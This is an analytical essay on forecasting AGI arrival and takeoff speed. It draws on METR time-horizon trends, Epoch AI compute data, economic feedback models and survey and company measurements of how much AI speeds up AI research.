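Suppose the best model had a horizon of 16 hours in May 2026, the most that METR could then measure reliably. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 125 times as long, or about seven doublings. If each doubling takes four months, AI would reach a one-year horizon 28 months later, in September 2028.

Both the doubling time and the required horizon are open to dispute, so the table gives the months needed from May 2026 for a range of each. The last three rows use horizons that Kokotajlo and Lifland have proposed for the Automated Coder.

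| Horizon required | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 10 | 14 | 24 |
| One working year | 21 | 28 | 49 |
| Three working years | 26 | 34 | 60 |
| 125 working years | 42 | 56 | 98 |

The dates run from March 2027 to mid-2034. Raising the required horizon from one year to 125 years exactly doubles the wait, because 125 is also the ratio between 16 hours and a year. A very large disagreement about the horizon therefore changes the date about as much as a modest disagreement about the doubling time.

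The middle column has been roughly right so far. With a doubling every four months, 16 hours in May becomes a 40-hour work week in October, which is close to what METR reported in November.

The doublings on this chart may not be equally hard, even where the trend is a straight line. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models crossed the 2-to-30-minute range between 2023 and early 2025, so part of the apparent speed-up in those years may come from the scale. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues more broadly that no measure of AI capability has equal units like the degrees on a thermometer, so a bend in any trend may come from the measure used.

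Time horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR wrote in January 2026 that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software work. That gap is five to seven doublings, or roughly two years of progress at the current pace. If AGI must do virtually all cognitive tasks, its arrival could depend on how soon AI improves in its weakest areas.

### The gap between benchmarks and real work

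METR's usual tasks are self-contained and have answers that a program can check, but most jobs are messier. The people METR times also know little about the project beforehand, so they are more like new hires than experienced staff. So an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that an AI can replace an employee for a day.

Epoch AI tested six leading models on the kinds of tasks it gives its employees, and staff graded the results by hand, as Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* No model met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have nearly the same ECI score, but Astra averaged 65% against that standard and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss which findings mattered. However, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

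Programming shows a similar gap. The SWE-bench benchmark uses real problems from open-source software, and an AI's code change passes if it satisfies the project's automated tests. A 2026 study found that maintainers of such projects would reject about half of the passing changes, because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions.

METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its own researchers scored the designs and found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

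*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons predicted from ECI scores with those OpenAI and Google observed in their own internal use of AI. At 80% success, the predicted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Critics suggested that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, and that Anthropic, which has published less of this data, may be far ahead of both.

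A constant gap would delay arrival without changing the slope of the trend. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months per doubling. But Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark forecasts implied. If the gap keeps growing, the table above is far too optimistic.

Weak judgement could also lengthen takeoff measured from the Automated Coder, since AI might write all the code long before it can choose good experiments. If takeoff is measured from AGI, weak judgement mostly delays the arrival of AGI.

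### Why the trends mainly inform arrival

The time-horizon scale measures AI's ability by how long people take to do the same tasks. To place a task on the scale, METR needs a person who can finish it, or a good estimate of how long one would take. Once the horizon is infinite, the scale can't distinguish an AI that just matches people from one a thousand times better, and takeoff speed depends on that difference.

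The ECI has no such ceiling in principle, but it needs tasks that the best models still fail, and these are getting scarce. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar situations. Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks, as METR did, but writing and checking them becomes difficult as models overtake the people who would do it.

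Over the years behind these trends, companies bought more chips, hired more researchers and gathered more data, so even accurate benchmark scores reflect all three together. To estimate the returns to research effort, r, we need to know how much of the improvement came from software and how much research that took. The same benchmark trend can fit very different values of r. Suppose effective compute doubled ten times, with six doublings from chips and four from software. If cumulative research effort doubled twice over the same period, r is 2 and fully automated research would accelerate. If it doubled eight times, r is 0.5 and progress would slow down.

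### What GPT-5 did to one forecast

GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and disappointed many people who had expected a leap. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that he had thought there was a reasonable case for a time horizon of eight hours by then. Horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, which was faster than before but not the jump he had considered plausible. After GPT-5, he cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

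Greenblatt thought full automation by 2029 would probably require AI to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028. To get there, the length of tasks AI can complete at that success rate would have to double every 96 days, but he expected it to double about every 170 days. He also thought getting from month-long tasks to fully automated research engineering would probably take more than another year.

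Progress then turned out faster than a 170-day doubling time. Starting from METR's revised 3.6 hours for GPT-5, Greenblatt's rate gives about 7.5 hours when Opus 4.6 appeared in February 2026, but the estimate was about 12 hours. For late November, it gives about 24 hours, but the estimate was about a work week. The February difference is weak evidence of faster progress, since 7.5 hours is well within that estimate's uncertainty interval. The November difference is stronger evidence. Greenblatt expected a two-week horizon around the start of 2028. At METR's latest rate, it would arrive in about March 2027.

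Cotra made a similar mistake in January 2026. Her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By March she thought this forecast was much too conservative.

In hindsight, Greenblatt gave too much weight to a few months of ordinary progress. His claim about the gap between a long time horizon and automated research is still untested, but results from Epoch AI and METR suggest the gap is large. GPT-5 led him to update only his dates. He drew no conclusion from it about how fast AI would improve after taking over the research, and the model's scores would not have supported one.

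### When the trend itself speeds up

A steepening benchmark trend can be evidence about takeoff, because it may be an early sign that AI is speeding up AI research, but several other things can also steepen a trend.

Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI using internal benchmarks, and its models' scores had followed a straight line for some time before Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, rose above it. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reads the scores off Anthropic's chart as about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview. That is a gain of about eight points in two months, which would have taken six months on the earlier trend. Anthropic's estimate of the speed-up depended heavily on which model it treated as the start of the faster trend. The slope rose 1.86-fold if the faster trend began with Opus 4.5, and 4.28-fold if it began with Opus 4.6. Nine days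 after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, which was back on the earlier trend.

The writer Benjamin Todd considered several explanations in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and found two the most plausible. The first is that Anthropic might just have been catching up. It had been behind on the index, and outsiders who converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale found Mythos Preview about on trend for the industry. The second is that the model might be unusually large, since it cost about five times as much to use, which suggests about five times the size. A company can make a jump like that once, but can't keep multiplying its training budget at the same rate. Under either explanation, scores would jump once and then return to rising at the old rate.

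Reinforcement learning is another possible explanation, particularly for the faster growth since 2024. *METR Time Horizons* notes that the ECI also began rising about twice as fast in early 2024. The post predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a large part of companies' computing power. A reader noticed that 80% time horizons already seemed to have returned to their earlier slope after o3. If this explanation is right, growth should slow as the share of training compute used for reinforcement learning levels off.

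AI might also be learning general skills, such as planning and correcting its own mistakes, that carry over from week-long tasks to month-long ones. Time horizons would then keep accelerating even if AI didn't help with the research. One of Todd's readers doubted this, arguing that a junior programmer who can handle a multi-week feature still can't run a million-line project. This explanation would bring AGI closer, but it gives little information about r because it concerns the shape of the time-horizon scale.

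Faster benchmark progress is direct evidence about the takeoff loop only if AI is causing it by speeding up the research. Anthropic rejected that explanation for Mythos Preview. Its staff attributed the gains they could identify to human research done without significant help from the models of the time, though the company declined to publish the details. To show that AI is responsible, a speed-up would have to persist over several models and occur without faster growth in chips or staff. Preferably, it would also increase as the AI doing the research gets better.

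Evidence from the first months after Mythos Preview favored a one-time jump over a lasting speedup. In June, METR judged Mythos 5 to be roughly on trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* calculated, as an unlikely hypothetical, that monthly doublings would produce a time horizon of more than 11,000 hours by the end of 2026. In November, the actual horizon was about 40 hours.

Evidence from late 2026 suggests that progress has sped up. Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index, above the earlier trend, and METR considered the related Mythos 5.2 a substantial step beyond Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Anthropic also gave METR access to unreleased models and internal data for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the assessment's central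 estimate is roughly twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. He notes that results from the public models alone could still fit a one-time jump at Mythos Preview, but that results from the unreleased models rule this out. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, METR's investigators think the pace may have picked up for a mixture of reasons, but that AI's help is now probably most of the reason it stays high.

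This is the best evidence so far that the feedback loop has made a benchmark trend accelerate. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. But the index shows only that the trend accelerated, not why. METR's argument that AI is the cause relies largely on evidence that Anthropic redacted, and METR says much of that evidence can plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

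Even if METR is right about the cause, we can't tell from a doubled pace whether r is above 1. AI could give research a large boost that then shrinks because of diminishing returns. As Cotra points out, AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. If progress stays at about twice the old rate while the models doing the research get much better, that would suggest strong diminishing returns. If the pace keeps rising without faster growth in chips, a fast takeoff becomes considerably more likely.

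## What does growth in computing power tell us?

AI companies have increased the computing power used to train their largest language models about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) also reports that training costs rise about 3.5-fold a year, and that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. Together, these two rates multiply to about 5.2-fold a year, which accounts for all of the growth. Higher spending produces about three quarters of the doublings in computing power. If budgets stopped growing and chips kept improving at the same rate, training compute would grow only about 1.5-fold a year.

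The supply of chips has grown more slowly than the largest training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. People also cite a doubling time of seven months, which refers to the total computing power of all AI chips. Epoch AI found that this total had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A slowdown in sales shows up later in the total, which grew 2.6-fold in the latest year measured, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

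The computing power used in training runs has grown faster than the supply of chips because companies trained for longer and used a larger share of the world's chips. Neither trend can continue for many more years. Epoch AI found that training time had grown 1.4-fold a year, and expects this growth to stop around 2027 because runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile. Without it, fivefold annual growth in training compute would slow to about 3.6-fold.

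The leading developers' share of the world's AI chips can still rise. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later, when it had 10% to 15% of the world's working AI chips. The five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. If the top two start with a fifth of the world's chips and quadruple their computing power every year while the world total triples, they will have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on, they can't grow much faster than the industry as a whole. To sustain fourfold growth, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending each year from a base of perhaps $1 trillion, which is almost 1% of world output. Four doublings would bring spending to about 16% of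 world output.

### Forecasts of a slowdown

Money may run short sooner than that. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Liu's *AI infrastructure faces four hurdles* (2026) reports that research firms at an industry forum in October thought investment in American data centres was still accelerating, but that power supply, construction speed, immature technology and funding could all slow the expansion.

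In November the research firm SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of spending on AI chips in 2030 to $923 billion. EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) attributes the cut to slower revenue growth at the leading AI developers, tighter financing and delays to 5.8 gigawatts of American data-centre capacity. *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (456X Semi-AI, 2026) attributes most of it to falling prices and says the quantity of silicon falls far less, so the cut implies a smaller loss of computing power than of spending. SemiAnalysis now expects spending of $627 billion in 2027, so its forecast for 2030 implies growth of about 14% a year. If performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, the computing power of new chips would still grow about 1.7-fold annually, though that is well below 2.5-fold.

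Others expect a sharper slowdown. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* predicts that growth in the world's AI computing power will fall from about 2.2-fold a year today to 1.25-fold by 2031. The main reason it gives is a shortage of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly, starting sometime between 2027 and 2029. An increase as large as the one in the roughly six years after ChatGPT's release would then take 20 to 25 years.

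Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, by contrast, argues that growth in computing power, investment and energy use can all continue until 2030. It names investor sentiment, strict regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most likely causes of a slowdown. These forecasts differ more on when growth will slow than on whether it will. Epoch AI calls the current pace unsustainable unless AI transforms the economy, but does not expect a "wall", because the stock of chips can keep growing for years on a flat budget.

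### From chips to an arrival date

To turn a chip forecast into an arrival date, a forecaster has to decide what happens to software when chip growth slows. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume a very tight link. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and software efficiency (S) improves at the rate:

S′ ∝ S^(1 − β) × E^λ

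E is experiment compute, λ sets how much additional experiments help, and β is the same as in Kwa's equation. Research labour doesn't appear in this equation. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of software efficiency settles at λ/β times that rate. Both parts of effective compute then depend on the growth of chips. If the time horizon rises as a fixed power of effective compute, halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of the horizon.

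Whitfill and colleagues checked the fixed-power assumption on two families of openly available models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but were trained in nearly the same way. A single slope relating computing power to time horizon explained about 91% of the variation that remained after allowing each family and benchmark its own starting level. The curve flattened a little for the largest models, and Whitfill and colleagues don't regard the result as decisive.

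They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. The model projected that AI would reach a 50% time horizon of one month in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% reliability, the same milestone was delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress they require falls in the slow period.

Those dates are already too late. METR's November figures, a time horizon of about 40 hours that doubles every 3.6 months, put a one-month horizon in mid-2027. Time horizons have also grown much faster since 2024 than before, but Epoch AI's trend for training compute shows no matching acceleration. Epoch AI has limited data on closed models after early 2025, so it could have missed one. The mismatch counts against strict proportionality, although a one-off shift of computing power into reinforcement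 learning could also explain it.

To see how much the choice matters, suppose AGI needs either a thousand or a million times the effective compute of the best models at the start of 2027, and software efficiency improves 3.5-fold a year, as Whitfill and colleagues estimate. With fast chip growth, training compute keeps growing fivefold a year. With slow chip growth, it grows fivefold a year for two years, then 1.5-fold a year as budgets level off. In the last column, software progress also slows in the same proportion as chip growth.

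| Effective compute AGI needs | Fast chip growth | Slow chip growth, software unaffected | Slow chip growth, software slows too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | May 2029 | September 2029 | August 2030 |
| 1 million times | October 2031 | November 2033 | March 2040 |

The slowdown delays AGI by four to 15 months if AGI is close, and by between two and more than eight years if it is far off. The chip forecasts therefore matter little to someone who expects AGI in 2028, but a great deal to someone who expects it in the 2030s. If AGI hasn't arrived by about 2030, it becomes less likely to arrive in any given year after that, because each year brings a smaller increase in effective compute.

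### Would a later AGI take off faster?

Slower chip growth delays AGI or leaves its arrival date unchanged, but forecasters disagree about whether it makes AI improve faster or slower afterwards. According to the overhang argument in OpenAI's February 2023 statement, AGI would improve faster if it arrived later because more chips would be available to run it.

In the discussion of *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, readers pointed out that AGI could take ten years in two ways. Researchers might work on it throughout and need the whole decade to get the vast computing power it requires, so that they had only just enough when they succeeded. Or they might stop work for ten years and then build it almost at once. At the recent rate of improvement, a dollar would by then buy about 54 times as much chip performance, and AGI might run on a small cluster. Only the second case produces an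 overhang, so the argument assumes that something other than computing power, such as a missing idea or a ban, determines when AGI arrives.

Suppose chips become sufficient for AGI in 2032, but researchers don't find the missing idea until 2037. If the stock of chips grows 50% a year over those five years, developers start takeoff with 7.6 times as much computing power as they need. If research output rises in proportion to the chips, the 22-month and 166-month takeoffs in the stylised example shrink to about 3 and 22 months. So an overhang can greatly shorten takeoff without changing whether successive doublings get shorter or longer.

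Davidson's 2023 framework has the opposite implication. His median training requirement was 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms. Lowering it to 10^31 brings AGI forward, and it also raises the probability that AI goes from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them within a year:

| Time from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Requirement of 10^36 | Requirement of 10^31 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | about 25% | about 40% |
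| Under 3 years | about 50% | about 70% |
| Under 10 years | about 80% | about 90% |

In this framework, AGI arrives late because it needs a lot of computing power, so no surplus can build up. If AGI arrives early, companies can still expand their training runs quickly by using a larger fraction of the world's chips, which is central to Davidson's fastest takeoffs. If the requirement is very high, companies will have done most of that expansion by the time they meet it, and chip technology may also be approaching its limits.

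Developers' room to expand by taking a larger share of the world's chips is already shrinking. Two developers with a fifth of the chips could increase their computing power fivefold by taking over the rest, but with 80% they could increase it by only a quarter. The total stock will be much larger by the time they hold 80%, so a forecaster has to weigh a larger starting stock against slower growth afterwards.

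The two arguments also cover different periods, so both could be right. Davidson's numbers describe the approach to AGI, whereas OpenAI's statement is about what happens afterwards. A low training requirement could make the approach rapid, and a long wait for a missing idea could lead to a rapid takeoff after AGI.

To choose between them for the period after AGI, we would need to know why AGI was late and how much computing power each copy needs. The overhang is large if the first AGI needs only a small share of a company's chips, but there is none if it needs most of them, however many the company owns. Current evidence favors Davidson's assumption that computing power is the constraint, because chips were not piling up in early 2026 while researchers waited for an idea. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in the first months of that year, when OpenAI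 and Anthropic were competing for supply.

A long ban on large training runs could change that, since companies might keep buying chips to serve their customers. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* lists such a ban as a possible cause of an overhang, along with sudden advances in computing technology or sudden increases in funding for it. The AI Futures Model gave a slower takeoff when its developers delayed the Automated Coder to 2040, but that isn't independent support for Davidson. The model also ties arrival to effective compute, so it assumes that AGI isn't held up by the lack of a new idea.

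### How many AI researchers could existing chips run?

Even without an overhang, the chips that companies already own could run a very large research workforce. Chan and colleagues start with the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, that OpenAI's chips can generate, which is about 10^13 a day. They then estimate how many tokens amount to a day of research. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models generated an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. The division is simple:

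10^13 tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10^7 researchers

Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies employ thousands of human researchers, so even 2 million is hundreds of times their current research staff.

The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will need no more computing power to run than today's models. It also counts all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, which would leave none for paying customers. If the AI needed ten times as much computing power and customers used half the capacity, the estimate would fall from 20 million researchers to one million, which is still an enormous workforce.

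The size of the AGI workforce also depends on when AGI arrives. Epoch AI found that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, much faster than their raw computing power. If that growth continued and each AGI still took the same capacity to run, a one-year delay would make the workforce 4.6 times as large. A tenfold error in the estimate thus equals about a year and a half of growth. This is a small-scale version of the overhang argument, and it fails in the same way if AGI is late because it takes a lot of computing capacity to run.

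A million researchers may not speed up progress in proportion to their number. With Kwa's middle values, a thousandfold increase in labour multiplies research output by only about four, and in the model that Whitfill and colleagues use, it has no effect. Researchers may duplicate one another's work, and some problems have to be solved in sequence, so Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats limits on parallel research as a possible cause of slower progress. The workforce estimate is good evidence that research labour will be plentiful after AGI, but we can't infer much about takeoff speed from it until we know how much a shortage of experiment compute would hold that labour back.

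### Feedback through chips and revenue

Takeoff doesn't have to rely on software alone. AI could design better chips, so that the same factories produce more computing power, and it could help to build more factories. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the probability that each feedback loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself:

| Feedback loop | Probability it is enough by itself |
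|---|---|
| Better software | about 50% |
| Better chip technology | about 65% |
| More chip production | about 80% |

The slower the loop, the higher the probability, partly because diminishing returns are weaker in the slower loops. They have historically been much weaker in chip research than in other research, and building another factory of a known design takes few new ideas.

Revenue creates another feedback loop, because better models earn more money, which buys more chips to train and run better models. This is already happening. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. It also reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, and that this spending was growing about fourfold a year.

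*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these loops in one economic model. Research in each sector raises productivity there and in other sectors, and higher output funds more research and computing power. Diminishing returns work against both effects. If the loops together are stronger than the diminishing returns, growth becomes explosive, meaning the growth rate itself keeps rising. In simple terms, this requires each dollar spent on running AI to eventually return more than a dollar of output.

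Whether the economy passes that threshold depends on labour's share of income, how steeply returns diminish in each area of technology, and the fraction of tasks that AI has automated in each sector. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, puts the threshold at only 13% of tasks if AI automates the same fraction in every sector. Automating 8% would double the economy's long-run growth rate. Automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in the production of ordinary goods and services.

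In one simulation, AI fully automates software research and 5% of tasks in every other sector. The model then reaches a singularity, the point at which its equations give infinite output, within six years. No real economy can produce infinite output, so the result is better understood as growth becoming so fast that the model no longer applies.

Both the 13% threshold and the six-year result assume that tasks only people can do never hold back the rest. In an economy with such bottlenecks, each additional AI worker adds less than the one before, and the boost to growth shrinks. Davidson and colleagues find that growth can still become explosive if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough, but nobody knows whether it will. Passing the threshold also doesn't mean the singularity is near, since an economy only just above it could take many decades to get there.

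The six years begin when software research is fully automated, a milestone close to AGI, so the simulation is mainly relevant to takeoff. It matters most to people who think r is below 1, because it shows how chips and revenue could make progress accelerate over years rather than months, even if the software loop fades by itself. Without it, they might expect a very slow takeoff. The effect on when AGI arrives is probably smaller, though AI that helps to design chips before it can do everything will bring AGI somewhat closer.

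### How fast can the slower loops run?

Construction time limits how fast computing power can grow. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, assuming the chips to fill it are available. The supply bottleneck also keeps changing. Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory limited the output of AI chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and *Europe 2031* predicts that lithography machines will be the main constraint later. Even better-designed chips have to be made, installed and powered. If each turn of the loop takes two years, only three turns fit into six years.

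The revenue loop may also be weakening already, since slower revenue growth at the leading developers was one of SemiAnalysis's reasons for cutting its forecast. Epoch AI's calculation implies that computing power can keep growing fourfold a year only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth, but the economic loop can't produce that acceleration without the computing power. Software improvements and better use of existing chips may sustain AI progress until economic growth accelerates, or investors may lose patience first.

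AGI could relieve some of these constraints, since millions of expert AI workers might find faster ways to build. But much of the delay comes from physical work, and abundant cognitive labour can't speed that up much until robots can do more of it.

The growth rate of chips matters more in a slow takeoff than in a fast one. In the stylised example, superintelligence was ten doublings of capability beyond AGI. If capability rises in step with effective compute, 2.5-fold annual growth in chips provides about 1.3 of those doublings in a year, and Europe 2031's 1.25-fold growth provides about a third of one. In a one-year takeoff, software therefore has to provide nearly all of the doublings, whichever chip forecast is right. Over five years, the faster rate provides 6.6 doublings and the slower one 1.6, so slower chip growth could add years to a takeoff that is already slow.

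## What do measurements of AI's help to AI researchers tell us?

If takeoff is fast, nearly all of the improvement has to come from software, and AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies. Uplift is the factor by which AI raises its users' output. Its present level matters mainly for when AGI arrives, because uplift speeds up research now and indicates how much of a researcher's job AI can already do. Takeoff depends more on how steeply uplift rises as AI becomes more capable, since that determines whether each new model speeds up AI development more than the last one did.

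Tracking how fast uplift is growing requires repeating the same measurement on several generations of models. Suppose two companies both have an uplift of 2 today, but with the previous generation of models one had an uplift of 1.9 and the other 1.2. A survey this month would find the same uplift at both, although the next generation will probably add much more at the company that started from 1.2. Most published figures are single measurements or come from surveys that changed between measurements.

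A single measurement can still change a forecast by years. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt expected the Automated Coder in about four years, but said he would cut that to about 1.3 years if he came to believe that Claude Mythos Preview had made Anthropic's technical staff four times as productive. The change would come mostly from learning that AI was closer to the milestone than he had thought, and less from expecting faster progress.

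### Trials and surveys

People use "uplift" for several different quantities. Greenblatt prefers "serial labour acceleration", which is how many times faster a company's employees would have to do everything, from coding to meetings, to make up for losing their AI. A second measure is how many times more employees the company would need to make up for the same loss. This number should be higher, because doubling employees' speed helps more than doubling their number. A third measure is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI, which exaggerates the benefit if people took on some of that work only because AI made it quick.

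METR ran the best-known experiment in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. The tools were far weaker then, and the developers' inexperience with them explains part of the result, so the slowdown is out of date. The 40-point gap between belief and measurement still matters because several of the later figures rely on people's own estimates.

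METR tried again in late 2025. By then, Kwa writes, developers wanted to use AI so much that a randomised trial could no longer measure its effect. (If developers hold back the tasks they would hate to do by hand, the trial covers only those where AI helps least.)

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders, and asked separately how much AI increased the speed and the value of their work. These can differ because AI might, for example, let a researcher build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of several days, even though the project hardly needed one. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the medians for the three questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

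Even the value figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and keen users of AI may have been the most likely to reply. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents reported gains of tenfold or more in at least two answers. METR could check public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

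Survey respondents also put their uplift at 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and expected 2.5 in March 2027. They therefore expected growth to slow, from 54% in the first year to 25% in the second. I would not rely much on this trend, because they gave all three numbers at the same time, partly from memory and partly as a guess.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a much larger figure from the company's March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Greenblatt guessed it was about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone, and thought well-informed Anthropic employees would put it closer to 1.5 than to 4.

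*Wunan's Shortform* quotes a median self-reported uplift of 2 from an earlier Anthropic survey of heavy users, so the figure seems to have doubled within months. But Anthropic's earlier surveys had fewer than 20 respondents. METR reviewed the survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that it gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of its small sample, framing and coarse answer options.

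### Code, agents and experiments

Company records don't depend on anyone's memory, but they mostly measure activity. Anthropic's code output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. Kwa reports that it reached 2.5 times that level at the end of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026, and Anthropic reports 8 times for the second quarter. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

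In September 2026 Anthropic also reported that AI was doing 26% of its research work autonomously in August, up from 1% in March. Such shares are hard to convert into uplift. Greenblatt points out that AI doing 90% of the work can be far less useful than a tenfold speedup, because people may still spend much of their time learning enough to tell the AI what to do.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, AI agents in the company's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour, whereas before June they had run for less time than people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at public prices. Willison (2026) describes a chart on which that figure was near zero in February and about $150 in June, and guesses that it jumped in late July because staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6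 Astra. If so, a better model made researchers use AI much more. But the amount spent doesn't measure how much more research they got done.

OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025. The company's computing power had grown too, so agents may explain only part of the increase. In over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, somebody stepped in at least once. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. OpenAI expects the work that is hardest to automate to take up more and more of its researchers' effort, so overall progress probably won't keep pace with these counts.

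Anthropic has also tried to measure models' judgement. Its staff found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher took an unhelpful detour. They showed various models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated Opus 4.5's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. These figures overstate the models' judgement relative to the researchers', because the staff picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time. But the staff tested every model on the same moments, so the 13-point gain is better evidence of how AI's help grows with capability than the polls are.

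### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

In a July 2026 note, Kwa worked out what Anthropic's eightfold rise in code implies about research. Researchers also think, write, plan experiments and talk to one another, and faster coding does little for any of that. Suppose they spent half their time coding before AI. A standard economic formula then gives:

uplift = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding) = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

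This assumes that AI doesn't help with the other half of the job. If AI made that half 1.3 times as productive, uplift would be about 3.2.

The formula also assumes a particular elasticity of substitution, which here means how easily more code can make up for less of the other work. One might expect the answer to depend heavily on that assumption, but it hardly does:

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
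|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

If coding is a poor substitute for researchers' other work, they shift time to that other work as coding gets faster, so they need an extremely large speed-up per hour of coding to produce eight times as much code. If it is a good substitute, they code nearly all day and need a much smaller speed-up. If no substitution is possible (an elasticity of zero), code output could at most double, however fast the coding. An eightfold rise is therefore evidence against the view that the rest of a researcher's work strictly limits how much code is useful, provided the new code is worth about as much as the old.

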